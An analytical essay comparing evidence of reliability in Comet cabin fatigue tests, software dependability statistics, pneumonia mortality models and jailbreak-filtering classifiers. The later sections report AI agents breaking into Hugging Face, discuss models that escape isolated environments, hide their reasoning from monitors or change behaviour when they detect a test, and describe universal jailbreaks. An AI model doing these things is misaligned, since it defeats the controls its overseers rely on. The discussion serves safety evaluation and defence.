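Unlike Durand and Lesley, who had a rule for when a model propeller would behave like a full-sized one, the engineers who tested the cabin of the de Havilland Comet in 1953 had no rule for applying their results to aircraft in service. The Comet became the first jet airliner to carry passengers on 2 May 1952, and in early 1954 two Comets crashed into the Mediterranean within three months. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) contains the findings of the official investigation.

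### The cabin tests and the accidents

The Comet cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners of its day. To keep the air inside breathable, the cabin had to hold a pressure about 8¼ pounds per square inch above that outside, roughly 50% more than usual. This difference is the working pressure, P. Every flight loads the cabin to P and unloads it again. Metal can fail from fatigue, which means it breaks after many repetitions of a load it would easily bear once. The higher the stress, the fewer repetitions it takes.

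De Havilland knew it was going beyond past experience and tested more severely than British rules required. The rules called for a cabin that could withstand 2P. The company designed for 2½P and tested two large sections of cabin to 2P. Its engineers believed that a cabin undamaged at 2P would not fail from fatigue at P, and the Air Registration Board, which set the technical requirements for British civil aircraft, agreed. The engineers also pressurised the front section about 2,000 times to slightly above P, but did not intend this as a fatigue test.

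Specialists began to doubt that strength tests gave enough protection against fatigue only in the middle of 1952, when the Comet was already carrying passengers. So in July 1953 de Havilland resumed testing the front section and applied the working pressure about 16,000 more times. By September the section had survived some 18,000 pressurisations in all, and then its skin failed at the corner of a window. The company concluded that the cabin was safe by an ample margin, because no Comet had made more than about 800 pressurised flights when these tests began and it was aiming for a life of about 10,000.

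On 10 January 1954, Comet G-ALYP crashed off Elba after 1,290 pressurised flights, killing all 35 people on board. The airline suspended its Comet services while a committee looked for possible causes. The committee thought fire was the most likely cause and ordered many modifications, but its only recommendation about fatigue concerned the wings. De Havilland's chief designer and chief structural engineer still thought the 18,000 test pressurisations removed any doubt about the cabin. Comets returned to service on 23 March. On 8 April a second aircraft, G-ALYY, crashed near Naples after 900 pressurised flights.

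The Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government research centre, then put a complete Comet cabin in a tank of water and filled the cabin with water too. Water hardly compresses, so a burst does little damage and investigators can see where it began, whereas a burst with air inside would have been like a 500-pound bomb. Pumps raised and lowered the pressure to simulate flights, and about once every 1,000 flights the engineers raised it to 1⅓P. The aircraft, G-ALYU, had made 1,230 pressurised flights in service, and its cabin failed after the equivalent of another 1,830, for a total of 3,060. The break again began at the corner of a window. One investigator thought the same cabin might have lasted only about 2,500 flights in service, because the tank did not reproduce engine vibration and some other loads.

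The tank test alone did not establish what had destroyed the other two aircraft. Walter Tye, the Air Registration Board's chief technical officer, thought it improbable that two cabins would fail at around 1,000 flights if 3,000 was typical. The investigators replied that structures built to the same drawings vary a great deal. Experience suggested that, at high stress, the strongest would last at least nine times as long as the weakest, and the lives of the three Comets differed by a factor of only 3.4. Tye accepted that fatigue would become the most probable cause if the investigators could rule out every other cause.

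The investigators also had a more direct test. If the cabin had burst, large pieces should have fallen away from the main wreckage, so they searched further back along the flight path. An Italian fishing boat brought up a piece of the cabin roof containing two small windows that covered radio aerials. The first fracture had run through this piece, and experts found signs of fatigue beside a bolt hole at the corner of one window.

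### Why the 18,000 pressurisations misled

The factory specimen had lasted 20 times as long as G-ALYY, more than twice the ninefold minimum for ordinary variation. This suggests that the specimen differed in some other way. Sir Arnold Hall, who directed the investigation, suspected that de Havilland's earlier strength tests on it were the cause.

His explanation depends on how high the stress was at the window corners. Gauges on G-ALYU led to an estimate of 43,000 pounds per square inch at the edge of the skin when the cabin was at P. The metal's breaking strength was about 65,000. De Havilland had calculated 28,000, but this was an average over two or three inches, and fatigue cracks start where the stress is highest. The company distrusted the new estimate because doubling the pressure should have doubled the stress to 86,000, yet its specimen had survived 2P.

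The specimen could survive because the aluminium alloy stretches before it breaks. At 2P, the small area at the corner stretched permanently while the metal around it remained elastic. When the engineers released the pressure, the surrounding metal sprang back and squeezed the stretched area. The next pressurisation had to overcome this squeeze before it could pull on the corner, so the stress there peaked lower than in a new cabin and the fatigue life was longer.

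De Havilland had pressurised the front section to well above P about 20 to 30 times, including twice to 2P, whereas G-ALYU had never gone above 1⅓P. The court concluded that this earlier loading was at least a partial explanation, though it had no direct proof. The specimen also differed from a real cabin in having a stiff wall across its open end, close to the critical windows, which could have made the surrounding structure stronger or weaker.

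R. H. T. Harper, de Havilland's chief structural engineer, told the court he had known that the strength tests might lengthen the specimen's life. He thought this didn't matter because 18,000 pressurisations far exceeded any immediate need, and the court considered that reasonable given what engineers then knew. Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety* traces the first article on fatigue to 1837. But de Havilland lacked a good estimate of the stress at the corners. Without one, Harper could not work out whether a specimen lasting 18,000 cycles after overloading meant that a new cabin would last 15,000 cycles or 1,000.

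The large number of cycles also made the evidence look stronger than it was. Fatigue damage accumulates, so success early in a cabin's life is poor evidence about its later life. The rule of three would have put the risk of failure below about 1 in 6,000 per flight only if each pressurisation had been an independent trial. All 18,000 cycles also happened to one specimen, so the test had a sample size of one for estimating how long Comet cabins last.

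Understanding the mistake led to a better test. The court recommended that engineers calculate the stresses throughout the structure, check them with gauges and test two complete cabins, one for strength and one for fatigue. A 1956 revision of the British requirements, quoted by Aerossurance, specified a fatigue test on a complete cabin that had not been used for strength tests. The University of Cambridge's *Fatigue cracked fuselage of Comet 2 jet aircraft* describes a wider change from testing components to testing whole aircraft. It also shows why engineers had to keep testing after they had found the cause. The Comet 2 had rounded windows, and in its tests the cracks started at rivet holes instead.

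### Testing for one failure in a billion hours

Even a test on the right specimen has limits when the acceptable failure rate is very low. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) starts from the best-known requirement in civil aviation, fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion (10⁹) hours of operation. Such a strict limit makes sense for a whole fleet. If 1,000 aircraft each fly about 3,300 hours a year for 30 years, they fly about 100 million hours in total. A system that fails once per billion hours still has about a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe somewhere in that fleet, and each aircraft has many such systems.

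To find how long a test must last, assume that the system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without a failure is

P(no failure in T hours) = e^(−λT).

As in the rule of three, setting this probability to 0.05 gives the test length for 95% confidence, T = ln 20 / λ, or about 3/λ. With λ = 10⁻⁹, the test has to run for 3 billion hours without a failure. That is about 342,000 years for one system, or 342 years for 1,000 systems running at the same time. If one failure occurs during the test, the total rises to about 4.7 billion hours, even if the failure was bad luck.

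A Bayesian calculation shows how little a failure-free period implies about a longer one. Suppose an engineer initially regards every failure rate as equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, high rates have become less plausible, and the probability density for λ is t·e^(−λt). The chance of getting through another s hours is the average of e^(−λs) over that distribution:

P(no failure in the next s hours) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−λs) · t·e^(−λt) dλ = t / (t + s).

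A system that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of lasting that long again. After 1,000 failure-free hours, it has only about a 1% chance of lasting another 100,000. To be 99% sure of the next 1,000 hours, the engineer would need 99,000 failure-free hours.

If an engineer's reasons for expecting a system to be reliable are worth as much as b hours of failure-free running, the formula becomes (b + t) / (b + t + s). Being 90% sure that a fleet will get through its 100 million hours then requires b + t to equal 900 million. A 10,000-hour test provides about 1/90,000 of that, and the rest has to come from what the engineer knew or assumed before the test.

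The answer also changes if the system may contain no dangerous fault at all. Suppose engineers think there is an even chance of this, and that a faulty system would have a 10% chance of passing their test. After a pass, the odds that the system is free of dangerous faults are 10 to 1, or about 91%. This is a much larger gain than the earlier formula allows, but someone has to justify the even chance. Test results alone could not justify it, though a mathematical proof might if the program is very simple.

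Finding and fixing faults does not overcome this limit either. Littlewood and Strigini analysed failure data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total running time grew nearly twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. This is probably because testing exposes the frequent faults first, so the remaining ones are harder to find and removing each improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault worse than the old one, so engineers need another long run to gain confidence in the repaired system.

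### Reliable aircraft without a complete theory

Airliners nevertheless became very reliable without 3 billion hours of prior testing or a complete theory of fatigue. The experts who advised the Comet court wrote that there was still much to learn about the physics, but considered the principles for designing against fatigue simple and well founded. This is a good objection to the view that engineers must fully understand a system before they can make it safe.

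Conservative margins can take the place of detailed understanding. A metallurgist, Professor A. J. Murphy, told the court that he saw no need to trace the exact point where the Comet's failure began. He said that if designers lower the general level of stress, the structure can tolerate the small variations that occur in manufacturing, but if they leave it high, they have to guard against even the most minute ones. A margin protects only against the kind of failure it was designed for, however. De Havilland had a generous margin on the pressure the cabin could withstand in a single loading, and the tests to demonstrate that margin probably made the fatigue test misleading.

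Redundancy lets engineers build a reliable system from less reliable parts. Wanhill, Molent and Barter list the Comet accidents among the cases that made the industry aware of fail-safe design, in which the remaining structure can carry the load after one part breaks. Redundancy also seems to offer a way to avoid the 3 billion hours of testing. If two control units fail independently, each once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Engineers can test for the individual rate with 300,000 failure-free hours, which 100 units would complete in about four months.

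The calculation assumes that the two units fail independently. If one failure in a thousand comes from a design fault that both units share, they will fail together about once in 100 million hours, which is ten times too often. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the standard calculations for redundant hardware ignore design faults, which are the main concern with software. Using testing alone to show that joint failures are rare enough brings back the original problem, because it requires observing an event that should almost never happen.

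Service experience has also made aircraft safer, because a design may fly for decades and investigators study its accidents. These lessons can come only after people have died, as the Comet's did. They are most useful when the next design resembles the last, but software often goes into radically new systems.

Regulators have sometimes had to decide without the evidence they wanted. According to *design for validation*, the British authority certified the Airbus A320, an airliner that depends on digital flight controls, although the authority's head of avionics conceded that it could not fully verify the software. The paper calls the move to such controls premature and recommends designing systems whose reliability does not depend on quantities that nobody can measure accurately. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related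 electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level but notes that extreme reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

Aviation engineers therefore worked without a complete theory, but they never relied on testing alone. They had to know what was likely to break before they could choose a useful safety margin, and which failures redundant parts might share before they could rely on redundancy.

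### Safety cases for AI systems

Industries such as nuclear power combine these kinds of evidence in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most capable AI systems could use safety cases to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

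The main claim in a safety case rests on smaller claims, and each of these needs evidence. An imaginary safety case for the Comet in late 1953 might have included the claim that the cabin would last 10,000 flights, with the 18,000 pressurisations as evidence. It would also have needed the claim that the specimen's fatigue life was a fair guide to that of a new cabin, and a reviewer could have asked what supported this. But writing the claim down would not have been enough, because Harper already knew of the weakness and judged it harmless, and a reviewer might have done the same. Somebody needed to measure the stress at the corners or test a new cabin.

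A safety case can combine test results with other evidence. Littlewood and Strigini concluded in 1993 that this raises the level of reliability people can demonstrate, but not far enough. Using many kinds of evidence in a safety case for an AI system therefore doesn't by itself justify claiming a rate of one catastrophe in a billion hours.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 28 September, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour that a scoring program scores highly. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star".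 It doubts that safety cases for AI can easily be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because of the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability".

OpenAI's guidelines rely heavily on precautions that limit the damage if a model misbehaves. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists better isolation of models during training, live monitoring and automatic pauses, as well as changes to training meant to make misbehaviour less likely. The guidelines also say developers should track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds that would block further training. They cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers should review each safety case, and that any of them should be able to veto the training run.

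A veto is useful when the evidence is incomplete because it settles who can stop the work, but it adds no evidence about how often the system will fail. De Havilland, the airline and the regulator could all have objected to the Comet's return to service in March 1954, but all had the same misleading test result.

NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that OpenAI restarted reinforcement learning on its most advanced models on 1 October, with additional safeguards. On the same day METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risks, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in the company's internal system. OpenAI can now repair these, but like the failures in the command and control system, they are little evidence of how many remain.

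By November the company was describing safety cases as part of its process. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says it requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and uses several layers of protection so that others can help if one fails. The value of this redundancy depends on how independent the layers are. A model that could escape its isolated environment and hide its reasoning from the monitor would defeat two layers at once. OpenAI tests the isolation by having teams of its strongest models try to break out, which should reveal some shared weaknesses but cannot show that none remain.

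### Where the comparison with aircraft breaks down

AI developers have an easier task than de Havilland had in some respects. Comet cabins differed in metal thickness and rivet-hole quality, but a developer can make exact copies of a model and test thousands at once. Software also does not wear out, so the constant failure rate in the calculation is more plausible for a fixed model and a fixed mix of requests than for a cabin. If the acceptable rate is one failure in a million requests, 3 million independent trials without a failure are enough, and a large company can run that many if it can reliably recognise failures. If the acceptable rate is one in a billion, a service that handles a million requests a day would need more than eight years to complete enough trials, and the company would have replaced the model by then.

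Exact copies of a model also share every flaw, so if a particular kind of request makes one copy do something dangerous, it can do so in every copy on the same day. By contrast, fatigue destroyed the two Comets at different ages, and the airline could ground the rest.

The cabin's designers also knew that raising the pressure in a test would raise the stress with it, at least until the metal began to stretch. Littlewood and Strigini note that software has no such continuity. It fails on specific, non-obvious combinations of events, and engineers have no single measure of stress for judging how near it is to failing. A developer can make test prompts harder or more hostile, but nobody knows how to test a language model at twice its working load and infer that ordinary use is safe.

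Lessons from service are also harder to carry over from one AI model to the next. What engineers learned from the Comet about stress around windows applied to other pressurised aluminium cabins, because the same physics governed the metal in all of them. A new AI model may have learned different behaviour from different data, and its developer often can't say which lessons from the previous model still hold. Some language models also change their behaviour when they detect a test, a problem de Havilland never had to consider when it put a cabin in a test rig.

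## An accurate pneumonia model that its makers did not deploy

De Havilland's engineers misread their fatigue test because earlier strength tests had changed the specimen. Medical records can mislead in a similar way, because doctors have already treated the patients in them. In the mid-1990s, a group of doctors and computer scientists, mostly in Pittsburgh, ran into this problem while training models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how the group rejected its most accurate models, which were neural networks, and chose a simpler one.

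### The task and the data

Pneumonia led to more than 900,000 hospital admissions in the United States in 1987 and cost over $3 billion to treat. The group wanted to find patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. That would save money and could also be safer for low-risk patients, since hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems.

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 adults from 78 hospitals. Each record contained 46 findings, such as age, blood pressure and whether the patient had asthma, and showed whether the patient died in hospital. About 11% did. The researchers trained the models on 9,847 of the records and tested them on the other 4,352.

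Caruana and colleagues compare models by their AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On one set of records, the neural networks scored 0.86, while logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up a weight for each finding, scored 0.77. On the 14,199 records, the networks scored only about 0.02 higher than logistic regression.

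Even that small lead may overstate how useful the networks were to a doctor deciding whom to send home. The important figure for this decision is the death rate among patients the model expects to survive. Cooper and colleagues used each model to select between 10% and 60% of the patients as likely survivors, and the death rates in these groups were always within one percentage point of each other. When about 30% were selected, all the rates were below 1.5%. None of the other methods differed significantly from logistic regression.

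Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) found that plain accuracy is a poor guide to this decision. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, they used a program that learns if-then rules and varied the penalty for classifying a patient who later died as low-risk, relative to the penalty for classifying a survivor as high-risk. Of the 4,352 test patients, 451 died.

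| Relative cost of a missed death | Patients called low-risk | Deaths among them | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,305 | 422 | 89.9% |
| 10 | 2,926 | 88 | 73.6% |
| 30 | 1,521 | 15 | 44.6% |
| 80 | 287 | 1 | 16.9% |

Of the 451 patients who died, the most accurate version classified 422 as low-risk, so it would have been useless for choosing whom to send home. The doctors wanted a death rate of about 1% in the low-risk group. The program achieved this when wrongly predicting survival was weighted 30 times as heavily as wrongly predicting death, but more than half of its predictions were then wrong.

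### How treatment made asthma look safe

On one of the datasets, the rule-learning program produced a rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients. Asthma makes untreated pneumonia much more dangerous. The rule still matched the records because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

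As an invented example, suppose that 20% of asthmatic patients with pneumonia would die at home and 6% would die in intensive care, while 11% of other pneumonia patients die under their usual treatment. If every asthmatic patient goes to intensive care, the records will show a death rate of 6% for asthmatic patients and 11% for the others. A model trained on these records will correctly predict that the next asthmatic patient to receive intensive care has a 6% risk of death. If a doctor sends the patient home because of that prediction, the risk rises to 20%.

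The model estimates

P(death | findings, usual care),

but a doctor who is thinking of sending somebody home needs

P(death | findings, sent home).

Records of hospital patients include no one treated at home, so they cannot be used to estimate the risk of dying there. Ambrosino and colleagues acknowledged that any model trained on these records assumes that low-risk patients would be no more likely to die at home than in hospital, and they planned to check this assumption against a study that included outpatients. Such a study would have helped only partly, because doctors choose whom to send home, and the asthmatic patients they send are probably the mildest cases.

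A larger test set from the same hospitals would not have exposed the error either. The asthmatic patients in it would have received the same intensive care, so the extra data would only have made the researchers more confident in the rule.

The group assumed that the neural networks had learned the pattern too, and could have dealt with it by, for example, retraining a network without asthmatic patients. Logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but the researchers could fix that by changing one weight from negative to zero or positive. They rejected the networks, giving up some measured accuracy, because they couldn't inspect them for other errors that the measurements would miss. Caruana and colleagues point out that if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned to recommend sending them home, and nobody would have known.

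### A readable model with similar accuracy

In 2015, Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 records with a newer method, a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions. It has the form

log-odds of death = baseline + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ).

Each fⱼ is a curve that converts one finding, such as age, into points of risk, and each fⱼₖ does the same for a pair of findings. Each extra point multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7. The curves can take almost any shape, so the model can represent a risk that stays flat until age 50 and then climbs. A person can also plot each curve and read it.

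The model's AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a method that combines many decision trees. This recovered most of the neural networks' earlier lead. The model had 56 terms, few enough for a person to inspect them all.

The asthma pattern appeared again. The curves also suggested that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the risk, patterns the original group had not recognised as a problem. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care, but they say this needs investigation. An odd shape in the heart-rate curve revealed that no patient had a recorded heart rate between 40 and 120, apparently because the people who compiled the records had entered normal values as zero, the same code they used for missing ones.

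Doctors can repair this model by deleting the asthma curve or redrawing it so that asthma adds to the risk. If they redraw it, they have to use their own judgement about how much risk to add, because the records don't show how much. Either repair would probably lower the model's score on the test set, where asthmatic patients also survived more often, so somebody judging by that score alone would conclude that the model had got worse.

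Removing the asthma finding and retraining the model could be worse than editing the existing model. Caruana and colleagues point out that removing a finding changes the curves of the findings correlated with it. Wheezing is also among the 46 findings, so the retrained model could learn the same pattern from wheezing.

Larger models are also harder to read. In a separate study of hospital readmissions, the same method produced a model with more than 4,000 terms. Caruana and colleagues illustrated it with the six most important terms for each of three patients. Doctors could question individual predictions this way, but they could easily miss a dangerous pattern that affected a rare kind of patient.

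### Trusting a process that nobody can follow

Philosophers have debated a similar question about computer simulations. Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to someone who does not know every element relevant to justifying its result. It is essentially opaque if human limits prevent that person from knowing them all. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) interprets knowing these elements as being able to access every step of the justification and check them all in a finite time.

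The neural network in the 1997 comparison had only about 600 weights, so a patient person with a calculator could have worked through one of its predictions. But they still would not have known what the network had learned about pregnancy, which was closer to what worried the doctors. The rule-learning program's models contained 475 conditions on average, only somewhat fewer, but a doctor could read each rule separately and disagree with it.

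Durán and Formanek argue that people can be justified in believing the results of an opaque process if the process is reliable, meaning it produces trustworthy results most of the time. They call this view computational reliabilism and adapt it from a theory of the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who used the example of an espresso machine. A good cup makes the next cup more likely to be good if it came from a reliable machine, but not if a bad machine made it by luck.

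Goldman's theory doesn't require people to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek add that researchers must be able to give reasons for trusting the methods they used to establish its reliability. They write about simulations but think much of their argument extends to other uses of computers. Durán and Jongsma (2021) discuss trust in medical AI in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*

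Durán and Formanek list four sources of reliability, and the pneumonia case tests all of them:

- **Verification** checks that a program correctly carries out its mathematical model. The networks would presumably have passed.
- **Validation** compares a model with the world, with its intended use in mind. The group had validated its models as predictors of death in hospital, but it intended to use them to choose patients to send home.
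- **Robustness analysis** looks for results on which very different models agree. Here it would have misled people. Logistic regression, the rules and the 2015 model all found that asthma lowered the risk, because all of them had learned from patients who got the same care.
- **A history of success** did not yet exist for a new system.
- **Expert knowledge**, in Durán and Formanek's view, is rather weak evidence on its own because experts can be idiosyncratic. But it was expert knowledge that exposed the asthma rule.

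They list verification and validation as a single source. Someone who applied computational reliabilism strictly would not have trusted the networks, because nobody had tested them for the intended use. But researchers can apply the theory correctly only if they notice that the test differs from the intended use.

The philosopher Alex John London thinks that people often ask for explanations in medicine when they should ask for tests. In *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, he writes that professionals routinely overestimate their own ability to predict and underestimate statistical methods. He argues more broadly that medicine has long relied on treatments that work for unknown reasons. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies on the plausible theory that removing as much tissue as possible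 would stop breast cancer from returning, and they harmed many women before trials showed that the theory was false. When knowledge of causes is this incomplete, London puts more weight on tested accuracy than on explanation. He adds that insisting on explanations would harm patients if it led doctors to use a less accurate model.

London does not accept that the network in the pneumonia case was biased. It correctly predicted who would probably die under standard treatment, which was what the records could show. A hospital could use it to find patients who need more care than they usually get. London would restrict each system to the decisions it has been tested for, and would want a trial comparing it with ordinary care before doctors used it.

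The comparison with aspirin is limited because the evidence for aspirin came from people who took it, whereas nobody had sent patients home on a network's advice and counted the deaths. London's own standard would therefore also have ruled out ordinary use of the networks. London would accept good results from a trial, but Caruana (2017) argued in a talk that even a hypothetical model trained on a million patients, with an AUC of 0.95, would be unsafe to use unless a human expert could understand and edit it.

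Emily Sullivan, a philosopher of science, argues that people can come to understand a phenomenon through a model whose workings they cannot follow. In her view, weak evidence linking the model to the phenomenon is what limits their understanding instead. The asthma case supports her. Intensive care was not among the 46 findings, so even someone who understood the network completely would have learned only that asthma lowered the predicted risk. The explanation had to come from people who knew how hospitals treated asthma.

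However, Sullivan's claim is about understanding, and a hospital also has to decide what to do. Ambrosino and colleagues knew where the records came from, so they already knew in general terms that the link was weak. But they could not tell from this which patients were in danger. The asthma rule identified one such group, which made a repair possible.

### What a randomised trial would have cost

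Cooper and colleagues recommended careful validation before anyone relied on such predictions, preferably in randomised trials. A trial of the kind London wants could in principle have caught the asthma error without anyone looking inside the network. The likelihood would have depended on the trial's size and design.

Suppose the investigators take patients whom the network rates as low-risk and assign them at random to home or hospital. In this invented example, 1% of those in hospital die, whether or not they have asthma. At home, 1% of the patients without asthma die and 11% of those with it. If 5% of the patients have asthma, the overall death rate at home is

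0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 11% = 1.5%.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between death rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

patients. With rates of 1% and 1.5%, that is about 7,700 in each group. By the end of the trial, about 39 people would have died at home who would have survived in hospital. Investigators who checked the results along the way might have stopped sooner, but only after enough deaths to make the difference clear.

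The trial would then have shown that sending these patients home was dangerous, but not which of them it endangered. The hospital might have abandoned a system that was safe for 95% of the patients it selected. With only 1,000 patients in each group, the investigators could expect about 10 deaths in hospital and 15 at home. That difference could easily arise by chance, so the hospital might have adopted the system.

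If the investigators had suspected from the start that asthma was the problem, they could have run a much smaller trial, with only about 100 asthmatic patients in each group. About 10 more of those patients would have died at home than in hospital. But even this trial would be unnecessary, because a doctor with that suspicion should refuse to run it and keep admitting asthmatic patients.

Researchers could also have looked for the error without risking anyone's life by changing the asthma entry in existing records from "no" to "yes" and checking whether the network's predicted risk fell. Repeating this test for each of the 46 findings would not take long or require examining the network's internals. This weakens the argument that the group had to give up neural networks to find such errors. But there are 1,035 pairs of findings and many more combinations of three or four, so the researchers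 could still have missed a pattern that appeared only in an unusual combination. They would also have needed a doctor to judge which changes in predicted risk made medical sense.

### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Changing one entry and recording the effect is a simple post hoc explanation, which describes how a system behaves without reproducing its internal steps. Critics object that such explanations only approximate what the system does. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the Hastings Center Report, argues that they can still improve users' working understanding of a system, improve the combined accuracy of doctors and AI, and help doctors justify their decisions. An approximation would have been enough in the pneumonia case, because the doctors only needed to know that asthma lowered the predicted risk.

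Other defenders of readable systems argue that patients benefit from a prediction only if doctors interpret it well and patients accept it. A less accurate model that doctors use properly could therefore do more good than a more accurate one that they misuse or ignore. This is a fair reply to London's claim about the harm from lower accuracy, but doctors can misuse explanations too. London warns that people may mistake the associations in a readable model for causes. A doctor who read that asthma lowers the risk, and didn't know that patients with asthma had received intensive care, might have believed it.

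The original group's experience gives some support to both sides. Its members could read their models, and they caught the asthma rule but missed the problems with chronic lung disease and chest pain. Their rule-based models each had between 90 and 427 rules, which is a lot to read critically. The asthma rule was also easy to notice because it contradicted something every doctor knows. A rule that a particular potassium level lowers the risk could be just as misleading without looking strange.

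An experiment could measure this by giving doctors a model with a planted error like the asthma rule and comparing how often they overrule its wrong predictions with and without an explanation. Measuring only their average accuracy would not be enough, because an explanation might help doctors with ordinary patients while making them trust the system more in the few cases where it is dangerously wrong.

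### What the reliability of the model depends on

A complete statement of how reliable the pneumonia models were would include many conditions that an AUC or a death rate leaves out. The patients were adults admitted to American hospitals between July 1987 and December 1988. The researchers excluded people with HIV and anyone who had been in hospital during the previous week. Models that are reliable for these patients may not be reliable in a clinic with different patients.

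Even for the same patient, the data available in use could differ from the data in the study. Cooper and colleagues used the most abnormal findings from the first 48 hours in hospital, whereas a doctor in an emergency department has to decide with what is known on arrival. A patient whose blood pressure fell on the second day might have received a lower risk estimate on arrival. The records also counted patients as survivors if they left hospital alive, even if they died at home a week later.

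Whether a model is reliable enough also depends on the decision it informs. The most accurate set of rules missed 422 deaths, and a far less accurate set met the doctors' requirement, because missing a death is much worse than admitting someone who would have survived anyway. A hospital looking for patients who need extra care would weigh the errors differently and might choose another model.

The treatment patients receive after a prediction is the hardest condition to hold fixed. A hospital can check whether its patients resemble those in the records, but it cannot keep their treatment the same if it uses the model to change who gets admitted. A successful trial would measure the death rate among patients treated on the model's advice. The hospital would need to check that rate again if doctors later changed how they treated asthma, even if the model stayed the same.

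## Jailbreak classifiers judged by reliability, cost and speed

Engineering performance is an unusually good standard for judging research on filters for dangerous requests. The pneumonia researchers could not test their models on the decision the models were meant to inform, but a filter's developer can test it on something much closer to its real job. Within months, the developer can count missed attacks and wrong refusals and measure how much computing power the filter uses. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described such a filter in January 2025 and, a year later, a successor that uses much less computing power.

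### What the classifiers screen

AI companies train their models to refuse help with, for example, making chemical weapons, but some users find prompts, called jailbreaks, that get around this training. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) focused on universal jailbreaks, strategies that work on the great majority of questions in a dangerous field. They reasoned that a non-expert would need reliable, detailed answers to a long series of questions before a model made much difference.

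The defence adds two classifiers, which are language models trained only to judge text. One reads the user's request. The other reads the answer as the main model writes it, and after each token (a word or part of a word) it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system stops the answer.

Training starts from a "constitution", a list in ordinary English of the kinds of content the classifiers should allow or block. For example, they should allow explanations of high-school chemistry but block content about acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for every category. The researchers then translate and reword these examples, imitate known jailbreaks, and add harmless requests from contractors. Each example is labeled harmful or harmless, and training adjusts the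 classifiers until their estimates fit the labels. To cover a new danger, the researchers edit the list and generate more examples.

### Results for each version

Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of the first prototype, and 183 active testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to extract answers to ten forbidden questions. None of their 113 reports contained all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable.

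The team then moved to a smaller classifier model, expanded the list of allowed content and reset the thresholds. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a shorter account of the same research, reports that 86% of 10,000 machine-written attacks succeeded without classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the 2025 design and compared it with three newer ones in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. In their rows of the table, an attack counts as successful if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. They set the amount of computation used by the 2025 design at 100.

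| Version | Successful attacks | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | no universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours | about 44% | high |
| 2025 improved version | 4.4% of machine-written attacks | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | adds 23.7% to the cost of running the main model |
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% | 100 |
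| One classifier reading request and answer together | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages with a probe | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The drop in computing overhead is large and easy to verify. Anthropic puts the final version's overhead at about 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first usable version.

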